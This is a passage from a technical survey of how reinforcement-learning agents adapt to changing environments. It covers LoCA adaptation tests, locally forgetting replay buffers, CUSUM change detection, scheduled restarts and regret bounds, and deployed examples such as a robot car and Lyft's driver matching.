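*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar test for artificial agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, far apart. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, so from most states the agent should head for T1. Then the reward at T1 falls to 1, so from most states the agent should now head for T2.

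The original test has three phases. In the first, the agent learns the old task thoroughly. In the second, it starts every episode in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it sees the new reward but nothing else. In the third, it can again explore everywhere, and the researchers measure how often it reaches T2 from the middle. The LoCA regret adds up the agent's failures over the third phase, measured in training steps. An agent that used the new reward to update its behavior across the whole environment during the second phase has a regret of 0.

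The next table gives results from a grid of 25 × 4 squares. The middle column is the regret of an agent that learned the second task from scratch.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa with eligibility traces | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Model with full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same, step size ten times smaller | 78,790 | 0 |
| Model, updating only the current state's value | 10,250 | 1,720 |

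The fourth agent learned more slowly from scratch than Q-learning, but it needed no further training after the local change. Learning a new task quickly and adapting quickly are therefore different abilities, and comparing agents on a single task cannot distinguish them.

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, which searches ahead with a learned neural-network model and had achieved excellent results on Atari games. On a mountain-car task with a second goal at the bottom of the valley, its best LoCA regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa with traces and tile coding. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa, which has no model, but more slowly than an agent with a good model could, even on this simple task. They also tried PlaNet, which learns a model from images and searches for good sequences of actions. It could not solve the original task, so the test could not measure how well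 it adapts.

### Why deep model-based agents failed

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, objected that the third phase measures ordinary relearning, which agents without models can also do. They instead measured average return from starting points throughout the environment during the second phase, while the agent was training only near T1. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases.

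They first compared three agents with tabular models, each making one planning update per step. All three learned the first task about equally fast, but only one passed.

- The successful agent updated the value of a randomly chosen state, so the new reward eventually reached states it could not visit.
- The second updated only the value of its current state. During the second phase, all its updates were near T1. Van Seijen and colleagues' agent of the same design had a low regret of 1,720 because its model was right and it could use it as soon as it could travel again. Wan and colleagues think that a similar limitation partly explains MuZero's result.
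- The third had a model that predicted two steps ahead without specifying the second action. Its predictions therefore assumed the old policy, which headed for T1, and remained wrong wherever the agent could not go.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm that the agents saw through 64 × 64 pixel images. Both failed the second phase. When they kept all the old data in a large buffer, the outdated rewards made DreamerV2's model overestimate the reward at T1. When they cleared the buffer at the change and refilled it with 50 random episodes, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere, which had not changed.

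Tile coding avoids much of this forgetting because an update changes only nearby predictions. Wan and colleagues used it in a modified version of linear Dyna, an older method that learns a linear model of the features. The original version plans from artificial inputs with a single active feature, which no real state has. The modified version plans from the features of recently visited states. It came close to the best possible return in the second phase of a mountain-car test, including versions with random transitions, while the original and Sarsa with traces failed. A neural-network version of the modified agent also failed, and with longer training it would have completely forgotten the reward at T2.

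### Forgetting only nearby data

The buffer dilemma arises because an ordinary replay buffer discards its oldest transition, regardless of where in the environment it came from. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposed instead discarding the oldest transition from the same neighbourhood as the new one.

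The agent first explores at random and trains a network to place states close together if a single action leads from one to the other. When a new transition arrives, the agent finds all transitions in its buffer that started within a set distance of the new one's starting state. If there are already as many as a set limit allows, it deletes the oldest and adds the new one. With a limit of 100, about 100 new visits remove all the stale data around a changed spot, while data from places the agent has not revisited stays in the buffer.

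With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna-Q passed the LoCA test in a mountain-car task and a small grid world. In the mountain-car task, the buffer kept about 30,000 transitions. The best ordinary buffer held all 4.5 million, and the agent using it failed. In the grid world, two agents with large ordinary buffers came close to the best return while their buffers held more new rewards than old ones and still contained data from elsewhere in the grid. Their performance fell as that data dropped out.

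PlaNet and DreamerV2 also passed the test on the simulated arm once they had a version of this buffer adapted to sequences. At the end of the second phase, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, whereas it predicted about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer.

These tests changed only rewards, and exploration was easy. On the arm, the goal was about 25 actions away on average. The buffer also relies on a fixed measure of distance, which becomes wrong too if pallets separate two neighbouring squares. The simplest implementation compares each new state with every state in the buffer, which takes a lot of computation.

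Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model as well as the data. Their agent groups states by reward and keeps a separate reward predictor for each group. When it detects an unusual reward, it clears that group's data and retrains only that group's predictor. It adapted much faster than agents with locally forgetting buffers, even when rewards were random and the zone around T1 became slippery. However, grouping states by reward suits a test with two rewarding places particularly well, and a change in a transition far from any reward might not trigger the detector.

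### Do newer agents do better?

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (October 2026) still uses the PlaNet and DreamerV2 results as its evidence about local reward changes. It concludes that learning a model and planning with it are not enough to ensure that an agent revises the right facts and keeps the rest.

Most tests of newer agents have let the agents revisit the whole environment, so the tests measure relearning. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged robot walk and then changed the strength of its actuators. They compared three replay buffers, one that kept the full history, one that used only the newest 10,000 transitions, and one designed to keep a diverse mixture. They measured the mean return after the change over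 five runs.

| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Diverse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actuators at half strength, permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One actuator fails permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength and full strength alternate | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Stale data hurt DreamerV3 even though it learns a model. After the permanent changes, it did much better without most of its history, but discarding that history hurt performance when the old conditions returned. The size of the change also mattered. In a separate set of runs, keeping only the newest 10,000 transitions gave a higher return than keeping the full history when the actuators dropped to 50% strength, but a lower return when they dropped to 60%.

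The result also depended on the agent. TD-MPC2, another agent with a learned model, gained almost nothing from discarding old data after an actuator failed, perhaps because it still performed well when it kept all of its data.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a real robot car with a learned model took about 10,000 steps to adapt to one change in its dynamics. That is fast for a neural network on a real machine, but a perfect planner in a small maze needs only a single observation to adapt.

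An agent also needs a way to turn an accurate model into behaviour. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) trained agents of the DreamerV3 family on one task after another and kept all their data. Their models still predicted the old tasks' rewards well, but their policies had lost the old skills. In all three runs, further reinforcement learning on imagined experience failed to recover a lost skill, while training the policy to imitate the best imagined attempts recovered it without any new experience. This result comes from only three runs and concerns returning to old tasks.

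### Wrong models, and replay as a model

An agent with a wrong model can do worse than an agent with no model. In Wan and colleagues' grid, Sarsa kept going to T1 after the change and collected the reduced reward of 1. The two model-based agents that failed mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, so Sarsa had a higher average return than either. Planning can also spread one error in the model to the values of many states. If the robot's model wrongly contains a door into the dock, every planning update near it raises the values of the surrounding squares, and the robot will abandon a good route to get there. The robot will discover that mistake when it arrives, but if the model wrongly contains a wall, it may never go there to test it.

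The line between agents with and without models is also less clear than these comparisons suggest. A replay buffer stores facts about the environment too, and replaying a transition from it is almost the same as step 5 of Dyna-Q, so Alver and colleagues call the buffer a "non-parametric" model. One difference is that Dyna-Q's table keeps only the latest result of each action, while an ordinary buffer also keeps stale results. A locally forgetting buffer removes much of that difference.

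A DQN with such a buffer could therefore, in principle, update its values for states it cannot visit to reflect a new reward at T1, by replaying the transitions that lead from those states to T1. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues write that an agent cannot adapt in this way without an internal model of the world. That is true only if a buffer of past transitions counts as a model. Unlike replay, a learned model can also predict the results of actions the agent has never tried. When these predictions are right, they can greatly reduce the experience the agent needs, but they are also the predictions based on the least data.

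## What do change detection and restarts gain, and how fast could any learner adapt?

An agent with a change detector doesn't need the compromise of a constant step size. It can learn as if its environment were fixed and discard old estimates only when it has good evidence that they are out of date. An agent without a detector can restart its learning on a schedule.

### A running statistic

Suppose charger A's reward averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault lowers the average to 9.5. No single reward can reveal this. A standard method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up the evidence. After each visit to the charger, the agent computes

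W ← max(0, W + 0.5 × (9.75 − reward))

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. If the noise is normal, the added term is the logarithm of how many times more likely the latest reward is under the new average than under the old one. Before the fault this term averages −0.125, so W keeps falling back to 0. Afterwards it averages +0.125, so W climbs.

With a threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.2, the agent gets no more than about one false alarm per 10,000 samples. W then needs about 9.2/0.125 = 74 samples to reach the threshold after the fault. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, give the general rule, a theorem that holds when false alarms are rare:

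delay ≈ ln(average number of samples between false alarms) / I

I is the average evidence per sample after the change. For normal rewards whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, it is d²/2.

| Shift in the average reward | Delay with one false alarm per 100 samples | Per 10,000 | Per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 921 | 1,842 | 2,763 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 74 | 111 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 28 |
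| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only 37 samples to the delay in detecting a shift of half a standard deviation. But a shift one fifth the size takes 25 times as long to detect.

A detector therefore helps most with large, sudden changes. If the average reward drops by two standard deviations, the alarm comes after about five samples, and the mean of the next 19 rewards is as accurate as an estimate with α = 0.1 ever gets. If it drops by only half a standard deviation, the alarm comes so late that an agent with α = 0.01 has already removed half the error.

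The same method also detects changes in transitions. Suppose the robot used to fail 1% of the time when it tried to drive forward from square B, and now the pallets make it fail every time. Each collision adds ln(100) = 4.6 to W, so two collisions are enough to detect the change.

These calculations assume that the agent knows what the environment will look like after the change. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that needs only the old average and standard deviation of the rewards. It detects a drop by adding up how far each reward falls short of the old average, minus a small allowance. Their agent first learns a policy, then records its rewards for a while to get this baseline, and then starts checking for a drop. The agent can miss a change that comes before the baseline is ready, and an agent that is still learning has no steady baseline.

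### The agent only detects changes where it looks

The 74 samples have to come from the affected charger. If the robot uses that charger on one visit in 40, it needs about 2,960 visits to collect them. If it never goes there, it never detects the change.

Watching the total reward instead of each place separately can make detection slower. If the changed place supplies one reward in 20, a detector for that place alone needs about 1,500 steps. The change shifts the total reward by only 0.025 standard deviations, so detecting it there takes about 29,000 steps if the noise is the same.

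Padakandla and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two environments produce exactly the same rewards and transitions under the policy that was best in the first, but a different policy is best in the second. An agent that always follows the old policy can't tell them apart, however good its detector is. They therefore make the agent take a random action with a small probability, even when it knows the best policy for every environment.

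The policy that earns the most is often not the one that detects changes fastest. Chen and colleagues show this for a shop deciding how much stock to order. Keeping the shelves full at all times costs money, but it makes a change in demand easiest to detect, because a shop that sells out can't tell how many more customers would have bought.

### After the alarm

After detecting a change, an agent still has to relearn unless it already knows the best policy for the new environment. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that knows the best policies for before and after the change loses at most about the expected detection delay times the largest possible reward, compared with an agent that knows when the change happens.

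One option is to keep the Q-table and explore more. MORPHIN, a method that de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) propose in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, watches the total reward of each episode with a relative of CUSUM called the Page-Hinkley test. After an alarm it sets ε back to 1 and lets it decay again. It also raises the step size when TD errors are large:

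α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^−(|TD error| − k))

With their setting of k = 5, a TD error of 0 leaves the step size almost at its base value, an error of 5 puts it halfway to the maximum, and an error of 10 puts it almost at the maximum. The best k therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, as the best θ did for IDBD.

In a simulated 9 × 9 grid, a goal with a reward of 100 moved between opposite corners every 300 episodes. Q-learning took 256 episodes to converge after the first change and did not converge after the second or third. MORPHIN converged after all three, in 136, 175 and 168 episodes. Over 1,500 episodes, MORPHIN needed about 23,300 steps and Q-learning about 40,700, which the paper reports as a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency. The Q-learning agent let its exploration decay and never renewed it, so much of this gain may come from exploring again. A Q-learning agent with a constant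 ε would have been a harder test.

MORPHIN can also handle new actions by adding a row of zeros to the Q-table for the new action and resetting ε. When a "jump" action became available after 300 episodes, MORPHIN used it to find a better route, while ordinary Q-learning, which had almost stopped exploring by then, kept using the old one.

The MORPHIN paper counts it as an advantage that the agent kept high Q-values around earlier goals. But a high value for a corner that no longer gives a reward is out of date, and it helps only if the goal returns there.

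In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN detected heavier traffic at episode 3,000 and recovered quickly. It also gained new signal phases at that point, so we can't credit the whole recovery to the detector. When traffic became lighter at episode 8,000, the detector missed the change because the new rewards were within the range of earlier rewards. Missing an improvement is a familiar problem, but here both agents' performance rose anyway.

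### One Q-table per environment

Context Q-learning, by Padakandla and colleagues, switches to another Q-table after an alarm. It works as follows:

1. The designer tells the agent in what order the environments will appear, for example A, B, A, B, but not when they will change or what they are like.
2. The agent starts a table of zeros for each distinct environment and learns in the first one with ordinary Q-learning.
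3. It records the state, reward and next state at every step. A statistical test looks for a moment that divides these records into two groups with different distributions, and shuffles the data to check that the difference is not chance.
4. When the test finds such a moment, the agent moves to the next environment in the order and continues with that environment's table.

The memory needed depends on the number of distinct environments, not the number of changes. If environment A returns, the agent resumes with the values it had when A ended.

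Padakandla and colleagues tested this on randomly generated decision processes. In the next table, the model-based method, UCRL2, restarts on a schedule.

| Total reward | One change in 2,000 steps | Three changes in 4,000 steps, A and B alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Both models known, only the change time unknown | 539 | not tested |
| Context Q-learning | 366 | 946 |
| Q-learning | 287 | 867 |
| UCRL2 | 177 | 440 |
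| Repeated Update Q-learning | 103 | 254 |

The agent that had both models earned only about 20 units less reward than perfect play. Context Q-learning earned 173 less than that agent, so learning the policies accounted for far more lost reward than detecting the change. The figure of 20 may understate the loss from detection, because the detector placed some changepoints earlier than the true change, which suggests that it used later data to locate them.

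Context Q-learning led Q-learning by 78 units with one change and 79 with three, although its advantage should grow when earlier environments return. The results varied a lot between runs. Repeated Update Q-learning did much worse than Q-learning here, contrary to Abdallah and Kaisers's results, possibly because the exploration strategy and step sizes were different.

Context Q-learning also did better than Q-learning in two simulated applications. Its long-run cost was 499 against 676 for a sensor that runs on harvested energy, and 1,100 against 1,400 for a traffic junction with four lanes. In the sensor test, the researchers evaluated the learned policies on both environments, and Q-learning had kept only a policy for the latest one, so that result is evidence more about remembering than about speed of recovery.

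If every environment is new, the stored tables are useless. The agent starts from zeros after every alarm, its memory keeps growing, and nobody can tell it the order of environments in advance. Dropping stale values can still help, as in the test with a single change, where the agent beat Q-learning even though no environment recurred. But if pallets close one corridor in a large building, restarting with an empty table also discards everything the robot had learned about the rest of the building.

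Following a fixed order also makes errors last. If the agent misses the change from A to B and detects the next one, it will use B's table in A, then A's table in B, until another error cancels the first. In the smallest test problems, the detector found 75% of changes. If misses are independent, it finds three in a row only 42% of the time. An older method, RLCD, doesn't need to know the order because it creates a new model whenever all its existing ones predict badly. In Padakandla and colleagues' simulations, it created more than four models for a single change.

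### Restarting on a schedule

An agent can also discard its estimates every L steps, whether or not anything has changed. To choose L, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent learning from scratch loses about √L in reward over L steps. A run of T steps contains T/L restarts, so the agent loses about T/√L in total to relearning.

Between restarts, the agent uses data that may be up to L steps old. If the environment changes by a certain amount within such an epoch, the agent can lose about that amount on each of its L steps. Adding this up over all epochs gives LD, where D is the total amount of change in the run. The dynamic regret is therefore about

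T/√L + LD

The two terms are equal when L = (T/D)^(2/3), and the total is then 2D^(1/3)T^(2/3). With a million steps and D = 8, L is 2,500.

| Steps between restarts | Lost to relearning | Lost to outdated data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 800 | 100,800 |
| 2,500 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 800,000 | 803,162 |

(The exact minimum is at about 1,575 steps, but the total there is only 6% lower than at 2,500.)

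The average loss per step is 2(D/T)^(1/3), or 4% in this example. A longer run does not reduce it if the environment keeps drifting at the same rate. Slowing the drift by a factor of 1,000 reduces the loss only by a factor of 10.

By the same calculation, an agent that detected changes could lose far less. Suppose D = 8 consists of eight jumps of size 1. An agent that restarted exactly at each jump would have nine stretches of about 111,000 steps and would lose about 333 in each, or 3,000 in total. Noticing each jump 100 steps late would add at most 800. The scheduled agent loses 40,000 because it restarts 400 times for eight changes.

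### The best possible regret

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, turned this idea into a Q-learning algorithm with a proof. They divide the run into episodes of H steps. For each step of the episode, they take the largest change in mean reward of any state-action pair from one episode to the next. They do the same for transition probabilities, where a pair's change is the sum of the absolute changes over all next states. The variation budget D is the sum of these largest changes over the run.

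If pallets close a corridor, one next state's probability falls from 1 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1, a total change of 2. D includes this change at each step of the episode, so with 20 steps the pallets add 40 to D. Closing every corridor at once would also add 40, because D uses only the largest change.

Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, resets every Q-value to the highest possible return at the start of each epoch. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, which includes an uncertainty bonus like the margin in UCB-1. With S states and A actions, its dynamic regret is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

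S^(1/3) A^(1/3) D^(1/3) H T^(2/3)

Mao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee less than

S^(1/3) A^(1/3) D^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3)

The two bounds match except for a factor of H^(1/3). The proof of the lower bound uses an environment that turns into a new, difficult decision process at regular intervals, so nothing the agent has learned helps with the next one. The limit comes from how much experience the agent needs, so a faster computer can't overcome it.

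A single closed corridor is much easier. With 100 squares, four actions, 20 steps per episode and D = 40, the upper bound falls below T, the most any agent could lose, only after about 128 million steps (ignoring constants and logarithms). A Q-table would recover from the pallets long before then.

Mao and colleagues simulated a combination lock, a task in which the agent must find a correct sequence of actions to reach a rare reward. When the lock changed abruptly, RestartQ-UCB collected 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts and 2.52 times as much as an epsilon-greedy agent with restarts. Good exploration therefore mattered more than restarting, at least on a task designed to be hard to explore.

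### What if nobody knows how much will change?

RestartQ-UCB requires D in advance to set the number of epochs. Mao and colleagues' second algorithm instead tries different numbers of epochs during the run and learns which yields the most reward. This search adds a term of H^(3/4)T^(3/4) to the regret.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, avoid the extra term in most settings. Their MASTER method runs many copies of a learning algorithm designed for a fixed environment. It divides time into blocks, and one copy is scheduled for each whole block. Other copies start at random times within the block and are scheduled for shorter periods. At any moment, the scheduled copy with the shortest duration chooses the actions and learns from them, while the others pause.

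The fresh copies explore again, so they can find a neglected action that has improved. MASTER restarts everything if a finished copy earned much more than the block's earlier estimates allowed for, or if rewards since the start of the block are far below the estimates.

If the environment is fixed within each of C stretches, MASTER's regret grows as the smaller of √(CT) and D^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T. MASTER achieves this without needing C or D as inputs, and no algorithm can improve on this growth rate, even if it is given both.

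Such a statement can leave out enormous constants, however. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculated when MASTER's two tests could raise an alarm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test statistic can exceed 1. For a run of a million steps, their formula gives thresholds of at least 15.6 for the test that looks for improvements and 5.2 for the one that looks for losses, so no change, however large, could trigger either test.

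A proof shows that a run must have at least 1.24 billion steps before both of MASTER's tests can work, which is about two years at 20 steps per second. In shorter runs, MASTER mostly acts like an agent that restarts at random. Its regret bound does not fall below T, the number of steps in the run, until the run exceeds 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. In simulations of bandit problems, which have no states, methods with a CUSUM-like detector consistently did better than MASTER, though they are less general.

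### Restarting less, and less often

In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) found that RestartQ-UCB is inefficient because each restart discards everything it has learned, and because it restarts even when its policy still works.

Their partial restarts raise each Q-value only by the largest amount its correct value could have risen under the variation budget. Suppose the highest possible return is 5, the learned value is 0.5, and the correct value can have risen by at most 1. The agent then resets the learned value to 1.5 instead of 5. This saves a lot of exploration when rewards are rare, but the agent has to know the budget.

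Adaptive restarts compare the reward the agent expects with and without a restart. The agent measures how many episodes it took to learn at the start of the run, and uses that as its window. If n windows remain, it restarts when

n × current reward < learning reward + (n − 1) × best reward

where each reward is a total over one window. Suppose the agent earned 20 while first learning and has earned 100 at best. With ten windows left, it restarts if its current reward is below 92. With two left, it restarts only below 60, because it would have less time to benefit. The rule needs to know when the run will end, and it can't detect an improvement that leaves the current reward unchanged.

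Selective restarts change only some Q-values. When the update target for a state-action pair differs from the target at its previous visit, the algorithm may raise or lower the values of the pairs that recently led to it. Nonaka and colleagues describe the size of these adjustments as heuristic.

| Simulated environment | Method | Reduction in dynamic regret relative to RestartQ-UCB |
|---|---|---|
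| Random decision processes, 50,000 steps | Adaptive and partial restarts | 74% |
| Combination lock with abrupt changes, 100,000 steps | Adaptive and partial restarts | 45% |
| Combination lock with abrupt changes, 100,000 steps | Selective restarts | 91% |

The 91% can't be attributed to selective restarts alone, because Nonaka and colleagues combined them with a different Q-learning algorithm, RandomizedQ, and did not report how RandomizedQ performs without restarts. The advantage also shrank after thousands of episodes. The problems were small, with five actions and five steps per episode, and each was run five times.

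RestartQ-UCB performed best when its uncertainty bonus was removed. Its regret proof depends on that bonus, so the guarantee does not cover the version that performed best.

### A limit on computation

An agent that is told exactly what has changed needs no new experience, but it still has to compute the new values. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) studied how much computation this takes.

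In their setting, each change moves probability from one next state to another for a single state-action pair. The algorithm has to keep an approximately correct value for the starting state. They proved that, over a long sequence of such changes, no algorithm can always do this with an average of much less than

S × A × H

operations per change. For an environment with a million states, four actions and 100 steps per episode, that is roughly 400 million operations. If each action has only a few possible outcomes, recalculating every value from scratch takes about as long. Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating.

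The theorem depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted but unproven conjecture about the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. It states that no method stays substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations as the conditions get longer.

The proof encodes a search problem in the environment. The problem is to decide, given two collections of n sets each, whether any set in the first contains one from the second. If the conjecture is true, no method is much faster than comparing all n² pairs. Papadimitriou and Peng represent the first collection by states and write the sets of the second into the environment one at a time, by changing transitions. After each set, the value of the starting state shows whether there is a match. Writing the whole second collection takes only slightly more than n changes, so if each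 update took much less than n operations, the agent would solve the search problem faster than the conjecture allows.

An adversary chooses these changes so that each one could affect a huge number of states. Ordinary changes often affect fewer. In the ten-square corridor, prioritised sweeping corrected everything with ten updates, however large the rest of the building was. Papadimitriou and Peng say that a worst-case result is never conclusive in deep learning, but they see theirs as a warning because researchers already find such changes difficult in practice.

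Even in the worst case, adapting to a new action is much easier than adapting to a change in an old one. Papadimitriou and Peng show that when an action is added, the time to update an approximate solution depends on the episode length and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states. A new action can only raise values, so each value can rise noticeably only a limited number of times, whereas repeated changes to a transition can raise and lower the same values indefinitely. The result assumes that the agent knows what the new action does.

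## How long do deployed controllers take to adapt, and should they keep learning?

The delays calculated so far are counts of visits and updates, but an operator needs them in hours. The robot that preferred charger A needed about 280 visits to detect that charger B had improved if its value rose from 8 to 12, and about 1,160 if it rose only to 10.1. At one visit a minute, those delays are 4.7 hours and 19 hours.

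| Visits before the robot switches | 20 visits a second | One a minute | One every five minutes | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (charger A drops from 10 to 6) | 0.4 seconds | 8 minutes | 40 minutes | 8 days |
| 280 (B rises to 12) | 14 seconds | 4.7 hours | 23 hours | 9 months |
| 1,160 (B rises to 10.1) | 58 seconds | 19 hours | 4 days | 3 years |
| 500,000 (B rises to 12, network with a full buffer of a million) | 7 hours | 11 months | 5 years | 1,370 years |

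A researcher can run 1,000 simulated robots at once and reset each one after a failure. With a real plant, there is usually only one copy, nobody can undo a failure, and every mistake does some harm. During the 280 visits, a robot with ε = 0.1 makes about 21 exploratory trips. Seven go to charger B and reveal the improvement. The other 14 go to chargers C and D, which have not changed. If one in ten of those 14 trips damaged the battery, the robot would damage it once or twice while finding one better charger.

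A change can also end before the learner adapts to it. Suppose charger B gives 12 for four hours every evening and 8 for the rest of the day. In the evening's 240 visits, the robot tries B six times on average, which raises its estimate of B's value from 8 to 9.87. Charger A still looks better at 10, so the robot typically misses the whole evening, and by the next one its estimate for B has fallen back to about 8. If the improvement lasted eight hours, the robot would benefit for a little over three of them. Adding the time of day to the state would help, but more practice would not help much.

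### How long to train between interactions

An agent can also train between moves on data it already has, but the environment keeps changing while it trains. Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that research on changing environments usually leaves out the change that happens during training, because the simulated environment waits until the agent has finished.

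In one example, a robot has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box, and each policy update takes one second. If the robot observes the box ten times and makes one update after each observation, it can predict the box's position well but has a poor policy for getting there. With four observations and three updates after each, it has a good policy but may head for the wrong place.

Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on dynamic regret that has two parts. With longer training, the error from an imperfect policy shrinks or stays the same, while the error in predicting the next environment grows or stays the same. For example, if the policy error starts at 1 and halves with every second of training, while the prediction error grows by 0.1 per second, their sum is smallest after about 2.8 seconds. If the environment changes ten times more slowly, so that the prediction error grows by 0.01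 per second, the best training time rises only to about 6.1 seconds. Because the policy error shrinks exponentially, the best training time grows logarithmically as the environment's rate of change falls. One case of their theorem has the same logarithmic form.

In simulation, they compared five amounts of training between episodes, from 38 to 190 updates, and 152 was close to the best. The agent, which was not a Q-learner, forecast the next environment and trained a soft actor-critic policy for it. Across three simulated robots and seven patterns of change, it earned the highest return in 14 of 21 settings. However, it could observe the changing quantity directly, with some noise. Using the theorem to choose the training time also requires knowing how fast the environment changes.

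### Minutes on a model car

Few studies have measured how long controllers take to recover on real equipment, and hardly any of those used Q-learning. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* tested DreamerV3, a model-based agent, on a 1:10 scale robot car that chose an action 20 times a second. The table converts the car's step counts to minutes and also includes the study's simulated four-legged robot.

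| Change | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy moves from simulator to real car: driving becomes stable | about 10,000 | 8 minutes |
| Same change: reward returns to about the simulated level | about 40,000 | 33 minutes |
| Socks on the real car's rear wheels | about 10,000 | 8 minutes |
| Simulated four-legged robot, one leg slowed to a third of its speed: walking becomes stable | about 5,000 on average | 4 minutes |

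The car's agent had already trained for 10 million steps in a simulator, which would have taken almost six days on the real car. On the real track, it first drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. The socks later cut its reward by about 20%, because the car sometimes spun in corners. The agent settled on driving more slowly and earned slightly less reward than it had before the socks, which may be the best possible with slippery wheels.

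The agent started to relearn when its prediction errors moved more than three standard deviations from their average. The socks caused a clear peak in the error for turning speed, but they barely affected the average error over all the measurements because averaging diluted the signal. Any detector that monitors a total has the same problem.

The study concludes that adaptation time is proportional to the size of the change, but two changes to one car can't establish that, and one run with the four-legged robot never stabilised. The researchers warn that the agent has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, which often rules out this kind of learning on real machines.

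### A pendulum that rusts

Behdin and colleagues simulated gradual wear. Their agent applies torque to a hinged rod to swing it upright and keep it there, while friction in the joint grows roughly with the square of time. The agent uses Sarsa with eligibility traces (λ = 0.95), tile coding, seven possible torques and a constant step size of 0.1. It learned throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the policy and ran it without further learning.

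With an ordinary pendulum, the later frozen copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. With the rusting pendulum, these copies did worse because they applied too little torque to overcome the extra friction, while the learning agent's performance stayed close to the best possible. The pattern held across 30 runs.

This confirms that a constant step size can track steady wear, but the test favours learning in several ways. The agent gets an accurate reward at every step, and dropping the rod does no damage. The rust also builds up over a run that would last only three and a half hours at 20 steps a second. A real joint might take years to rust, which would give an engineer plenty of time to retrain a frozen policy.

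### Matching drivers at Lyft

The ride-hailing company Lyft has used temporal-difference learning in live operation since 2021. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the method. The agent estimates V(s), the amount an available driver can expect to earn over the next few hours from a given place and time. After a trip with fare r and duration d, it makes the update

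V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where s′ is the destination. Every few seconds, Lyft pairs waiting riders with available drivers so as to maximise the total of these TD errors. Suppose a driver can expect $225 at the current location. Without discounting or cancellations, a $20 trip to a place worth $210 scores 20 + 210 − 225 = 5, while a $30 trip to a place worth $180 scores −15. Lyft would prefer the cheaper trip.

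Lyft's method estimates the values of places and times under the current matching policy, so it is not Q-learning. It has far more data than a single robot because all drivers share the same value function, and an idle driver supplies an update every four seconds with a reward of 0. A city with 1,000 idle drivers would generate 900,000 updates an hour. The value function is linear with overlapping features, much like tile coding, so places with few trips get their estimates from similar places and times. Lyft chose not to use neural networks because they were not transparent enough for such a critical system. In Miami, the estimated values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels a few days later.

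Lyft tested the method by switching the whole market between the old and new algorithms, because two groups of riders would have shared the same drivers. For each pair of consecutive periods, it randomly chose which algorithm went first, then reversed the order the following week. It also discarded data from around each switch. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so the periods had to last more than four hours. The measures settled slowly because drivers have to carry riders across the city before better matching can improve where the drivers are, not because the agent needed that time to learn.

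During the test, Lyft failed to find a driver for 13% fewer requests, and riders cancelled 3% less often. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The comparison was with a matching algorithm that ignored future earnings, so the results support using a value function. To measure how much of the gain came from updating that function continuously, Lyft would also have had to test the same function with its updates switched off.

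### Buildings and roads

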